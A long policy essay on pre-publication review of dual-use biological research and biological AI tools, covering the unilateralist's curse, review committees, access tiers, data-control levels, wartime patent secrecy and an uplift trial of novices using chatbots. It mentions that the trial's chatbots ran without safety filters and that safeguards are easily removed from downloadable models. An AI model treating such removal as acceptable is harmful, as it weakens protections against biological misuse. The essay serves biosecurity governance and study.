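It would be better if a single objection made the group reconsider the detail. The objector would have to explain who could misuse it and how, and the other reviewers would then decide whether to remove it. A lone specialist could still warn the others and persuade them, but a reviewer who was merely uneasy would find it harder to get a table removed.

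### When one team is enough to publish it

Often no single group controls a finding, because several teams could reach the same result and each can publish without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when each party acts on its own judgement, someone will act more often than is best for all, even if everyone wants only the common good. The team that publishes will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

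*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction may have paid too much, because every other bidder thought the item was worth less. Similarly, a team about to publish something that other capable teams have kept quiet about should ask whether those teams saw a danger it missed. Their silence is only weak evidence of danger, since they may never have looked into it.

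The mousepox paper may have come from the least cautious of several groups that faced a similar choice about whether to publish. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of other researchers who obtained surprising and potentially hazardous results and threw out their virus stocks without publishing. Even if those stories are true, the Australian team may have been right to publish, because the paper also helped defenders.

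The same arithmetic applies as for the reviewers, but here it makes publication more likely. If ten teams each hold a dangerous result and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one will publish is about 65 per cent. Even if one team never publishes, the chance that at least one of the other nine will is still about 61 per cent, so a single careful team can do little to prevent publication.

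To counter the unilateralist's curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. Teams could discuss the evidence before anyone acts, each could allow for the likelihood that it is the most optimistic, or they could defer to a group or an institution. Discussion is difficult with an information hazard, because a team may reveal the dangerous information by asking others for their opinion.

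*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues against the principle and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. People who defied the consensus have produced much of what others later recognised as progress. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to science in general, but a weaker reason not to apply it to a detail that could help someone start a pandemic, because a mistaken release may be irreversible and one success elsewhere would not make up for the harm.

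### Which mistake is more likely?

Too much caution is the main risk when only one team has the finding, other teams are unlikely to reach it soon, and any of many reviewers can remove details. The Paraphrase review partly fits this, since the team consulted widely and later restored material it had removed. But other protein designers could have repeated the basic experiment, so the team could not assume that staying silent would keep the weakness secret.

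When many teams can obtain the same result and each decides alone whether to publish it, the main danger is too little caution. Developers of biological AI models are in roughly this position, since many groups work with similar data and any of them can post model weights online. Unless the other developers adopt the same limit, restricting one model may do little except put its developer at a disadvantage.

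Both mistakes can occur with the same finding. A careful team may spend a year satisfying ten reviewers while a less careful one posts a similar result without any review. Defenders lose the careful team's explanation, and attackers still get the method. Making the careful team's review stricter would make this worse. It would help if the teams used the same review body, because ten separate chances of a mistaken release would become one, but a single bad decision would then affect everyone.

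Publishing a detail is harder to undo than withholding it, which is a reason to lean towards caution in a close case. But a withheld detail will be released later only if somebody reconsiders the decision, and most informal reviews end when the paper appears.

### Committees that have to explain their decisions

Diggans asked for more formal norms about what counts as a significant information hazard, and for a shared vocabulary for reviewers to discuss it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides something close to such a vocabulary, though it was designed for deciding which questions chatbots should refuse. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 questions in three sets: those that could contribute to a catastrophe, those about dual-use biology that verified scientists may need, and those that any user should be able to ask. Each question went through three rounds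 of review and needed consensus approval. The third set includes harmless questions about risky-sounding topics, which would help a manuscript committee by showing cautious reviewers what not to remove.

According to Atanda and colleagues, Snyder and co-authors argue that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) was meant to advise scientists on difficult dual-use experiments whenever they needed technical help, but was rarely consulted and stopped offering such help after the H5N1 dispute. They propose an independent authority that would give routine advice, let people report incidents without punishment and reserve penalties for more serious cases. Scientists might consult such a body earlier than they would a regulator that only punished them.

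*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) sets out a protocol that focuses on making each decision to withhold something accountable. Navaie wrote it for AI safety, but little in it is specific to that field. Its committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and an outside subject expert. If the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it still needs a named external reviewer for important safety claims.

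To restrict anything, the committee must complete and sign a form with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
- how plausible and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it
- the level of disclosure chosen
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision.

A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records what kinds of material the committee withheld, when it will review the restriction and who signed. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A challenge leads to a second review by a committee in which at least half the members took no part in the first review.

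This would correct several faults in the Paraphrase review. A reviewer who felt uneasy about a detail would have to describe a threat, and a restriction could not stay in place indefinitely just because everyone had forgotten it. Navaie's second hearing would also add the independent appeal that the IBBIS scheme lacks.

However, the protocol would need some changes for use in biology. It sets no voting rule. If all three members must sign before a restriction takes effect, the least cautious of them has a veto, which again makes release more likely. If each member independently had a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous detail for a harmless one, the committee would fail to restrict it 27 per cent of the time. A dangerous sequence should also stay private while the members argue, so the default during a dispute has to differ from the default afterwards.

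The public log could also create an attention hazard. If an entry showed that a team had withheld a method for defeating a particular defence, an attacker would know where to look, so some entries would have to be vague or wait until companies had fixed the weakness. Someone who challenges a restriction usually cannot see the withheld material, which makes it hard to argue that the material is harmless. The new members of the second committee can see it, but each further hearing reveals it to more people. In a small field, it may also be hard to find enough qualified people who were not involved the first time.

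Neither the RAND scheme nor Navaie's protocol requires a government official on the review panel. An official could bring knowledge of real threats, but a member of RAND's expert panel warned that information is very difficult to control once the government has it, even if only people who need it are supposed to see it. Reviewers could ask officials whether a type of attack worries them without giving them the sequences or code.

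Nobody has yet shown that either system leads to better decisions. RAND's researchers tried their questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of RAND's own projects. Navaie reports good agreement between people who used a related checklist to score eight published papers, but this did not test the committee procedure. In a more useful trial, several committees working under different rules would review the same old cases, including the botulinum and mousepox papers. The organisers could see how often the committees agreed and how often they withheld something that later proved harmless.

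## What lies between full publication and silence?

A team that decides a detail is too dangerous to publish can usually still share the rest of its work, and may be able to share the detail with a few people. To publish in a journal, the team also has to satisfy the editors, who may object to what the paper leaves out as well as what it reveals.

### How journals and preprint servers handle a worrying paper

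*Science* asks authors to say at submission whether their paper may be dual-use research of concern. The editors refer such papers to the editor-in-chief, who can consult outside experts. The Nature journals keep a network of biosecurity advisers, and a group of senior editors discusses any concerns and decides whether to seek advice. These journals expect the risks of publishing to outweigh the benefits only very rarely. Editors make the decision at both publishers, though their advisers may include people with a security background.

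Valda Vinson of *Science* told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that journals consider three kinds of exception to their rules on sharing data and code. The first is commercial property, which authors sometimes claim but editors often reject as a reason for withholding data. The second is privacy, which is a better reason and has familiar remedies, such as removing patients' names or hiding the location of an endangered species. The third is biosecurity, for which Vinson saw no good general solution.

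Editors can follow these procedures only if somebody notices the problem. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes MDAR, a reporting checklist that journals piloted between 2017 and 2019. The checklist gave authors a free-text box to disclose any dual-use oversight of their work. It included no question about how anyone had assessed the risk, and the journals relied on the authors alone to fill in the box.

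Preprint servers screen papers less thoroughly than journals do. bioRxiv, the main one for biology, checks submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk, but it aims to post papers within days and cannot examine each one closely. arXiv, which many computational researchers use, mainly checks that a paper is scholarly and in the right subject category. According to the National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025), workshop participants thought preprint servers lacked clear guidelines for assessing risk. Authors can therefore avoid a strict journal's review by posting the paper on a server first.

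To find out how much dual-use material reaches bioRxiv, Sharma and colleagues collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for listed agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms picked out 2,361 of them. The team then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the titles and abstracts of the newest 1,000 matches, and it flagged 232. This 23.2 per cent rate applies only to preprints that matched the keywords, because the search had already discarded more than 95 per cent of the collection. If the older matches resembled the newer ones, the model would have flagged about 550 papers in total, or roughly 1 per cent of the collection. A small group of human reviewers could manage that number, which works out to about five papers a week.

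The flags are not yet reliable enough to decide anything on their own. Nobody has checked them against human judgement on a large scale. A second model scored the same papers far lower, averaging 0.19 out of 5 across all criteria, compared with 1.16 for GPT-4.1. Abstracts also leave out the methods, code and supplementary files, where the most sensitive details are likely to be. A server could reasonably use such a tool to choose which papers a person should read.

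Workshop participants suggested ways to give editors and preprint servers a firmer basis for their decisions. Some proposed that authors answer a few screening questions, such as whether a model might make a pathogen more virulent. Most papers would pass quickly, and a "yes" would lead to a closer review. Other participants wanted experts to write guidance for publishers, with real examples of computational work that is safe to release and work that is not. The National Academies' summary of the proceedings also mentions assessing risks earlier and using training and publication standards to encourage better habits. These were suggestions from individuals, and no journal has to follow them.

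Screening questions about a single paper can miss a danger that comes from combining it with another. One participant gave the example of a study that explains how to get from A to B, followed by one that explains how to get from B to C. An editor who receives the second paper has to consider what a reader could do with both.

Funders can intervene earlier than publishers. In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, launched the Bio Funders Compact to encourage governments, foundations and investors to review biosecurity before funding a project. Such reviews could cover some of the developers who don't submit their work to journals. Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison told the workshop that many people who build biological AI tools don't care about journal publication and have bypassed the process completely.

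### Six options, from mildest to strictest

The mildest restriction is coordinated disclosure, which delays publication to protect the people who depend on a faulty defence while someone fixes it. Other scientists eventually get everything they need to repeat the work. The delay fails if nobody can make a fix, another team publishes first, or some companies never install the fix.

Authors who do not want to wait can remove the details that would help an attacker most. Readers then learn the conclusion but cannot fully check it. As in the H5N1 dispute, the restriction fails if readers can work out the missing details. AI can help them do this by finding and combining obscure facts.

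Developers can release some parts of an AI model and withhold others. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, point out that the code alone may be enough for reviewers to judge the developers' contribution. Releasing the training data as well gives much less protection, because anyone with enough skill and computing power could use the code and data to build an equivalent model.

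A developer can also offer a model only through a controlled interface, usually an API, which lets it screen requests, look for unusual patterns of use and cut off suspicious users. Other scientists can test the model's outputs but cannot inspect its weights, and they may be unable to reproduce earlier results after the developer changes the model or shuts it down. The protection fails if someone steals the weights, and it is weak if nobody checks the logs. Google DeepMind partly uses this approach for AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use an online version, while users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

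Managed access, as in the IBBIS scheme, lets approved scientists repeat the work in full, so it is often the best choice for a result that others need to check. But an approved scientist can leak a file, and a slow committee can delay honest scientists. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. These committees can take months to consider a request, and applicants find it difficult or impossible to appeal a decision.

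Developers who remove sensitive data before training, as EvolutionaryScale did with ESM3, can release the model openly for anyone to inspect or rerun. But vetted researchers also lose the abilities the model would have learned from that data. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale said at the workshop that the exclusion had made ESM3 less valuable to people who study viruses or develop vaccines. The approach fails if the model learns the same abilities from other data, or if someone adds back what the developer removed.

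The strictest choice is not to publish at all. This keeps the finding secret unless someone leaks it or discovers it independently. Outsiders can't repeat the work or catch mistakes in it, and defenders learn nothing unless the team tells them privately. Withholding can also harm the scientists' careers, and workshop participants said that researchers get no reward for deciding not to publish. A team that expects to withhold everything should ask before it starts whether the project is worth doing.

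### NTI's tiers for biological AI tools

Carter and Butchello's framework combines two of these options, the controlled interface and managed access. They drew on six case studies, interviews with 15 experts and a workshop in September 2025. The framework sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. What users have to show depends on the level and on whether they want the whole model or only API access.

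| Risk level | Example | Who can get the full model | Who can use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model trained on many kinds of protein or DNA, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
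| 4, high | A model trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

For models above level 1, API users face the same checks as people downloading a model one level lower. This gives developers a reason to build an API, which lets them reach more people while keeping control of the model.

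Developers choose a level by considering how much their tool could help with misuse. Carter and Butchello list scenarios for eight kinds of tool, adapted from a rubric by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. A tool may belong at a higher level if its developers used new experimental data, if it can produce designs very different from anything known, or if it works across many organisms. A full assessment would also need experts on how weapons programmes succeed and fail, and most developers have no access to them.

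The level 2 example shows how hard it can be to assign a level. The model works across many organisms, which is one of the warning signs, but it stays at level 2 because nobody has validated it in the laboratory. If another team later shows that the model's designs work, it may belong at a higher level, but by then hundreds of people could have downloaded it.

The checks on users become stricter with each level. At level 2, a registration form can confirm an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. At level 3, staff also confirm the user's identity, for example by video call or with government identification, and look for evidence, such as publications, that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, they verify the project itself, using grant documents, proof of institutional oversight or a conversation with a colleague who knows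 the plans.

DNA suppliers often ask for more than this before they fill their riskiest orders, including signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. The difference is reasonable because someone with a computer design still has to obtain the DNA and may be checked again then. It is harder to defend if the tool can produce designs that DNA screening would miss.

Licences restrict what users may do with a model after downloading it. At level 2, they may pass it on only to other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they may not pass it on at all. Like the IBBIS agreement, a licence cannot recall a leaked copy. For the riskiest tools, Carter and Butchello also suggest letting approved users work with the weights on a protected system that blocks export.

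The framework conflicts with the openness rules of most journals and many funders, and several people in the case studies had negotiated with publishers over what they could restrict. A hosting platform could give peer reviewers the full code, data and weights without releasing them to everyone. The reviewers at *Science* who wanted more detail about the Paraphrase work could have checked it that way. One participant in NTI's project suggested that journals should create or support such platforms.

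Academic scientists may have little reason to take part in managed release. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees wrote that these committees took years to give credit for open-source software, and that most still would not give similar credit for a managed release. A laboratory would also have to maintain the service for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap hosting, which would help with the cost but would not earn scientists credit towards promotion.

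### Biosecurity Data Levels

Another proposal would restrict certain biological data before anyone trains a model on it. It appeared in "Biological data governance in an age of AI", a February 2026 article in *Science* by Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and their co-authors. A companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues describes the levels and controls in detail. The proposal grew out of the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026, interview on the *Scaling Laws* podcast).

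Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. According to the companion paper, the researchers at the anniversary conference endorsed data controls in general, which is weaker support for these particular levels.

The test for each Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) is what an AI system could reasonably be expected to learn from the data:

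| Level | What a model could learn | Condition for access | Examples of added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
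| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use | A secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses with human pandemic potential worse than known natural forms | Pre-screening | Facial recognition, a record of where data came from |

The *Science* proposal includes government review before publication at BDL-4. Because the rules are meant to cover private researchers as well as government grantees, the review would need a new law. A law that let officials forbid publication would probably face a First Amendment challenge.

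The secure systems for BDL-3 and BDL-4 are called trusted research environments. Scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading it, and they take away only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY already lets researchers in England analyse health records this way. For the most hazardous data, scientists could not take away the raw weights of a model trained inside. The existing systems were not built for large AI training runs and would need expensive new computing to support them. Some other safeguards are also immature. For instance, hidden marks in a dataset may not survive editing.

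Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The lead scientist would classify a project's data before collecting any, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most concerning experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. If Congress is slow to act, they want NIH to write a first version of the rules for its own grantees.

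Bloomfield and colleagues argue that older US policies are too vague when they ask scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase. They expect the Board to replace the phrase with objective rules that name the virus families, types of data and quantities covered. Until someone writes those rules, two committees could put the same dataset at different levels.

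The levels also depend on an untested assumption about what makes a model dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues are most concerned about data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, because behaviour is hard to predict from genes alone. But they acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from sequences, the upper levels would restrict the wrong data, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the framework.

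### What if the data is already public?

The main objection to withholding training data is that other people can add it to an open model later if they can still get it. Pannu's answer is to control the data at its source. She told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, but nobody should post the data where people can download it anonymously. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers can release their models openly with less concern if access to the data needed to restore a dangerous ability is controlled.

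This is a good reply for data from experiments that nobody has done yet. Producing such data takes money and laboratory skill, so there may be only a few sources to control. The reply is much weaker for virus sequences that are already online, because the proposal deliberately applies only to new data. The proposal also depends on other countries, since a laboratory not bound by such rules could post similar data publicly. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system will work in the long run only if all countries with significant biological research adopt similar systems.

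Restrictions could do the most damage at the start of an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers the timing. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories were studying how it attached to human cells. Much of that work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Vaccine developers were using the data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, so a panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exemption for newly discovered human viruses would avoid the wait for a panel's decision, but nobody could take back the data released under it.

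### Fairness to scientists with fewer resources

Carter and Butchello warn that common measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the global South. A capable scientist there may lack an institutional email address or a long publication record. The framework therefore lets applicants who lack the usual evidence offer a reasonable explanation. One interviewee wanted a person to judge each case instead of an automated check. Vinson suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules.

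Offering a model through an API can be fairer than releasing it openly. Someone who downloads a large model still needs the computing power to run it and the expertise to get useful results. A well-designed API supplies the computing power and requires less expertise, so it may reach scientists who could not use the download. But it helps them only if the developer charges little or nothing.

Interviewees told Carter and Butchello that scientists abroad might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government. One said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Export controls could also be an obstacle for foreign applicants.

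The data levels could add a cost for small laboratories, which would need access to a secure computing environment. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay to build a shared one, with usage fees helping to cover its running costs. Poorer countries would need another source of money, and even modest fees could exclude some of their scientists. These countries may also be the ones that supply the virus samples. One workshop participant suggested that the communities the data comes from should have a say in its use and share in the benefits, much as the World Health Organization's members had agreed for flu viruses before the H5N1 dispute. A country that has to apply, and perhaps pay, to study data from its own outbreak may become less willing to send samples abroad.

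## Does review before publication reduce risk, and what does it cost?

A review succeeds if it stops someone from misusing a finding, delays the misuse, or gives defenders time to prepare. Only the last leaves a clear record. After the Paraphrase review, for example, anyone with access to the screening software could compare how it performed before and after the patches.

It is hard to measure whether review prevents attacks, because an attack that never happened leaves no evidence. If nobody misuses a redacted paper, the redaction may have worked, nobody may have wanted to misuse the paper, or someone may have tried and failed for another reason. Biological attacks are also so rare that a comparison of restricted and unrestricted papers would probably find none in either group. Delay is just as hard to detect, because an attacker who needs three years instead of one would not disclose it.

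### Eleven thousand secret patents

The closest case with measured effects is from the Second World War. In July 1940 Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one application in 25, for inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Gross, an economist at Duke University, studied the effects in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022).

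Officials chose the more important inventions to seal, so comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long inventions stayed secret, which arose because the government lifted nearly all the orders together on 30 November 1945. An invention filed in 1940 might have spent five years in secret, and one filed in 1945 only a few months. From archives he identified 8,475 sealed applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents mostly stayed secret.

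Longer secrecy meant less later invention, at least for firms without wartime research contracts. These firms' secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to attract a later citation than those from 1940, which had been secret for longer, after comparing each group with open patents of the same year and field. The difference was concentrated in citing patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so other inventors seem to have lost a few years of follow-on work but not the ideas themselves. Patents that officials had considered sealing but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy was the cause.

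Firms with a high share of sealed applications became less likely to patent in the same fields. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms. Gross cannot be certain whether these firms invented less or just stopped applying for patents. Products also reached customers later. Du Pont's chemical catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the new technical terms from secret patents, but about a tenth of those from patents that officials had never considered sealing.

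The wartime policy of keeping some patents secret appears to have kept technology out of public view. New terms from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. Other wartime security measures probably contributed, and word counts cannot show what foreign spies obtained.

The programme also made secrecy easier to impose than to lift. Any one of four agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to end it early, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe". The Paraphrase reviewers showed a similar bias by removing details until everyone was satisfied.

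For biology papers, the study is better evidence of the harms of secrecy than of its benefits. Scientists build on each other's results much as inventors do, so hiding a method is likely to delay later work. But the wartime orders hid whole inventions, while a redacted paper still reveals that the result is possible. Redaction should therefore do less damage to later research, but also conceal less from an attacker. The incentives also differ, because the firms lost a chance to sell a product, whereas an academic mainly loses credit.

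One result may support managed access. Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to the patents of firms with wartime research contracts. These firms could ask permission to share sealed inventions, especially with military suppliers. But they also had the government as a customer, so sharing may not explain why they differed from other firms. The effect of secrecy on American invention as a whole is unknown, because the most heavily sealed fields were growing quickly both before and after the war.

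### What a count of flagged papers could show

A more direct test would be to count the manuscripts that journals flagged, changed or refused. Participants at the National Academies workshop heard how editors handle such papers case by case, but that account contains no totals. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a language model would flag about 1 per cent of recent biology preprints. This indicates how many papers might need attention, but doesn't show what reviewers did about them.

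Even complete counts would be hard to interpret. A journal that refuses almost nothing may receive few dangerous papers, or its editors may fail to recognise them. Recording when another team publishes each restricted detail would be more useful. That would show roughly how much time the restriction could have gained, and researchers could measure it without waiting for an attack. Journals could also record whether anyone used that time to build a defence.

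### Does secrecy distort the evidence on AI?

Readers will underestimate the danger if teams publish reassuring results and withhold alarming ones. When companies publish alarming conclusions without the data, readers may overestimate the danger, or dismiss it as sceptics did after Anthropic's summary in 2023. A pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), found few public, systematic attempts to measure whether AI helps unskilled people do laboratory work.

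Secrecy is only part of the reason evidence is missing. Some experiments also cannot responsibly be run. Steph Guerra of RAND said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that researchers cannot test the whole path to a biological weapon because that would mean letting someone build one. Making parts of a weapon to prove the point would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

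Researchers can use harmless materials and publish openly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study for the non-profit Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology answers.

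Four people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) without. The difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot group did get further through almost every stage. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean chatbots hindered people, to 2.62 times.

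The trial also went through pre-publication review. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the results and approved publication. Two funders each had a seat on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. This gave the industry a say in whether to publish evidence about its own products, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

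Because the team published its methods and numbers, readers can see how little the main result proves. The team had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the chatbot group to finish. Far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with so few people finishing, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Readers can also see that the team registered its main test in advance and added the pooled analysis afterwards.

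Still, the result surprised most experts and forecasters, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), and several lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat. A common explanation for the result was tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from text.

### What the transcripts revealed

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al.), a paper by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, challenged that explanation. The researchers examined the participants' chatbot transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any work by hand. The original team had counted people as choosing correctly if the right materials were among those they requested, but many of these people had also requested wrong materials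 and then used them.

| Participants with chatbots | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Appeared to have a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with a workable choice | 21% | 41% |

In the original count, most people failed at the bench despite having the right materials. About half of them, according to the recount, had already made a mistake on a problem that a computer could solve, and the chatbots had often given them bad advice. The recount changes the explanation for the failures but not the trial's main result. It cannot show how many of these people would have succeeded with better advice, since some might have made a mistake later in the lab work.

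A better chatbot can correct its advice more easily than it can improve a user's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They suggest that future trials with more advanced models could therefore find a larger effect. But testing a model's answers doesn't measure whether a novice would ask the right question, recognise a bad answer or follow a good one correctly.

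Other evidence on newer models is mixed. Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's own tests, people with doctorates worked faster and wrote better experimental plans with the company's Mythos and Opus models than with the internet alone, but every plan contained an error that would have made it fail. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who doubted the 2023 warnings, pointed out that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. SecureBio's scientists are less reassured. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), with four co-authors, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Mak also worked on the transcript analysis, so it would be useful for a team with no position in this debate to repeat the recount.

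Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for late 2026, but it will be hard for any such study to keep up with new models. Four new leading models appeared in the six months it took to publish the first trial. METR's contributor proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. The first trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and the contributor thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

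The case partly supports the claim that secrecy distorts evidence. If Active Site had released only the two completion rates, the tacit-knowledge explanation would have been much harder to challenge. But the recount depended on notebooks and transcripts as well as the paper, and a biosecurity reviewer might reasonably restrict raw transcripts. A second team of specialists with access to them can correct a mistake without making everything public.

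### The case for review

Supporters of review point out that publication is irreversible. METR's contributor accepts releasing a model before the next trial only if the developer can tighten its safeguards afterwards. No one can tighten safeguards on a published method or a downloaded model. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra said her team had found it easy and cheap to remove the safeguards from capable models that anyone can download.

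The possible harm is also very large. Suppose that a review delays a useful defence and 50 people die as a result, but that it also halves a small added chance that publication leads to a pandemic that kills a million people. The review breaks even if the added chance without review is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 1,000 it saves 450 lives on average, and at 1 in 100,000 it loses 45. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so two careful people can reach opposite conclusions from the same paper. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman raised another possible harm, telling The Irish Times that "one screw-up" would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine for years.

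Review can also give people time to prepare. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, said in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now. The delay is most useful when someone has something to fix, as the screening companies did.

### The case against review

Opponents reply that other people will make the same findings or do the same work. At the National Academies workshop, Gigi Gronvall said that stopping research or its publication in the United States would not prevent the next pandemic or bioweapon, because the work could continue elsewhere. Lynda Stuart made a similar point about withholding a biological model's training data, saying that a determined attacker could replace it.

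Guerra answers that no single measure has to stop everyone. RAND's strategy combines limits on information with controls on materials, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond to an attack and trace who was responsible. A restriction that stops only less capable people can still help, particularly if AI is increasing their number. This argument works well for details that are hard to work out, but it is weak when many teams will publish the same information within months.

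Gronvall also objects that restrictions slow the search for countermeasures. She linked gaps in knowledge of the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows to the difficulty of studying it. That effect is plausible, but pre-publication review probably accounts for little of it, because both disputed H5N1 papers appeared in 2012, while limits on funding and experiments lasted much longer. Some scientists likewise warn that tighter limits on AI's biological abilities could hold back drug discovery, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026).

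Review also gives power to officials and the institutions they trust. Gross found that wartime secrecy affected large firms less than small ones, and noted that established firms could benefit if it held back their rivals. Access to advanced biological AI could also favour large, established organisations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June 2026 that pharmaceutical companies already have protocols for dangerous materials and that AI companies could "piggyback" on them when vetting users. That would be efficient, but a new company or a poorly funded university may have no such protocols.

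Government testing raises a similar difficulty. In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million committed by OpenAI and Anthropic. A government laboratory may be able to run experiments that a private team could not, in which case outsiders would depend on it to publish unwelcome results about the companies that help fund it.

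Supporters of review can answer that rules can limit this power. The wartime patent orders had no expiry date, and inventors could not appeal. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 introduced renewable one-year orders and let inventors appeal.
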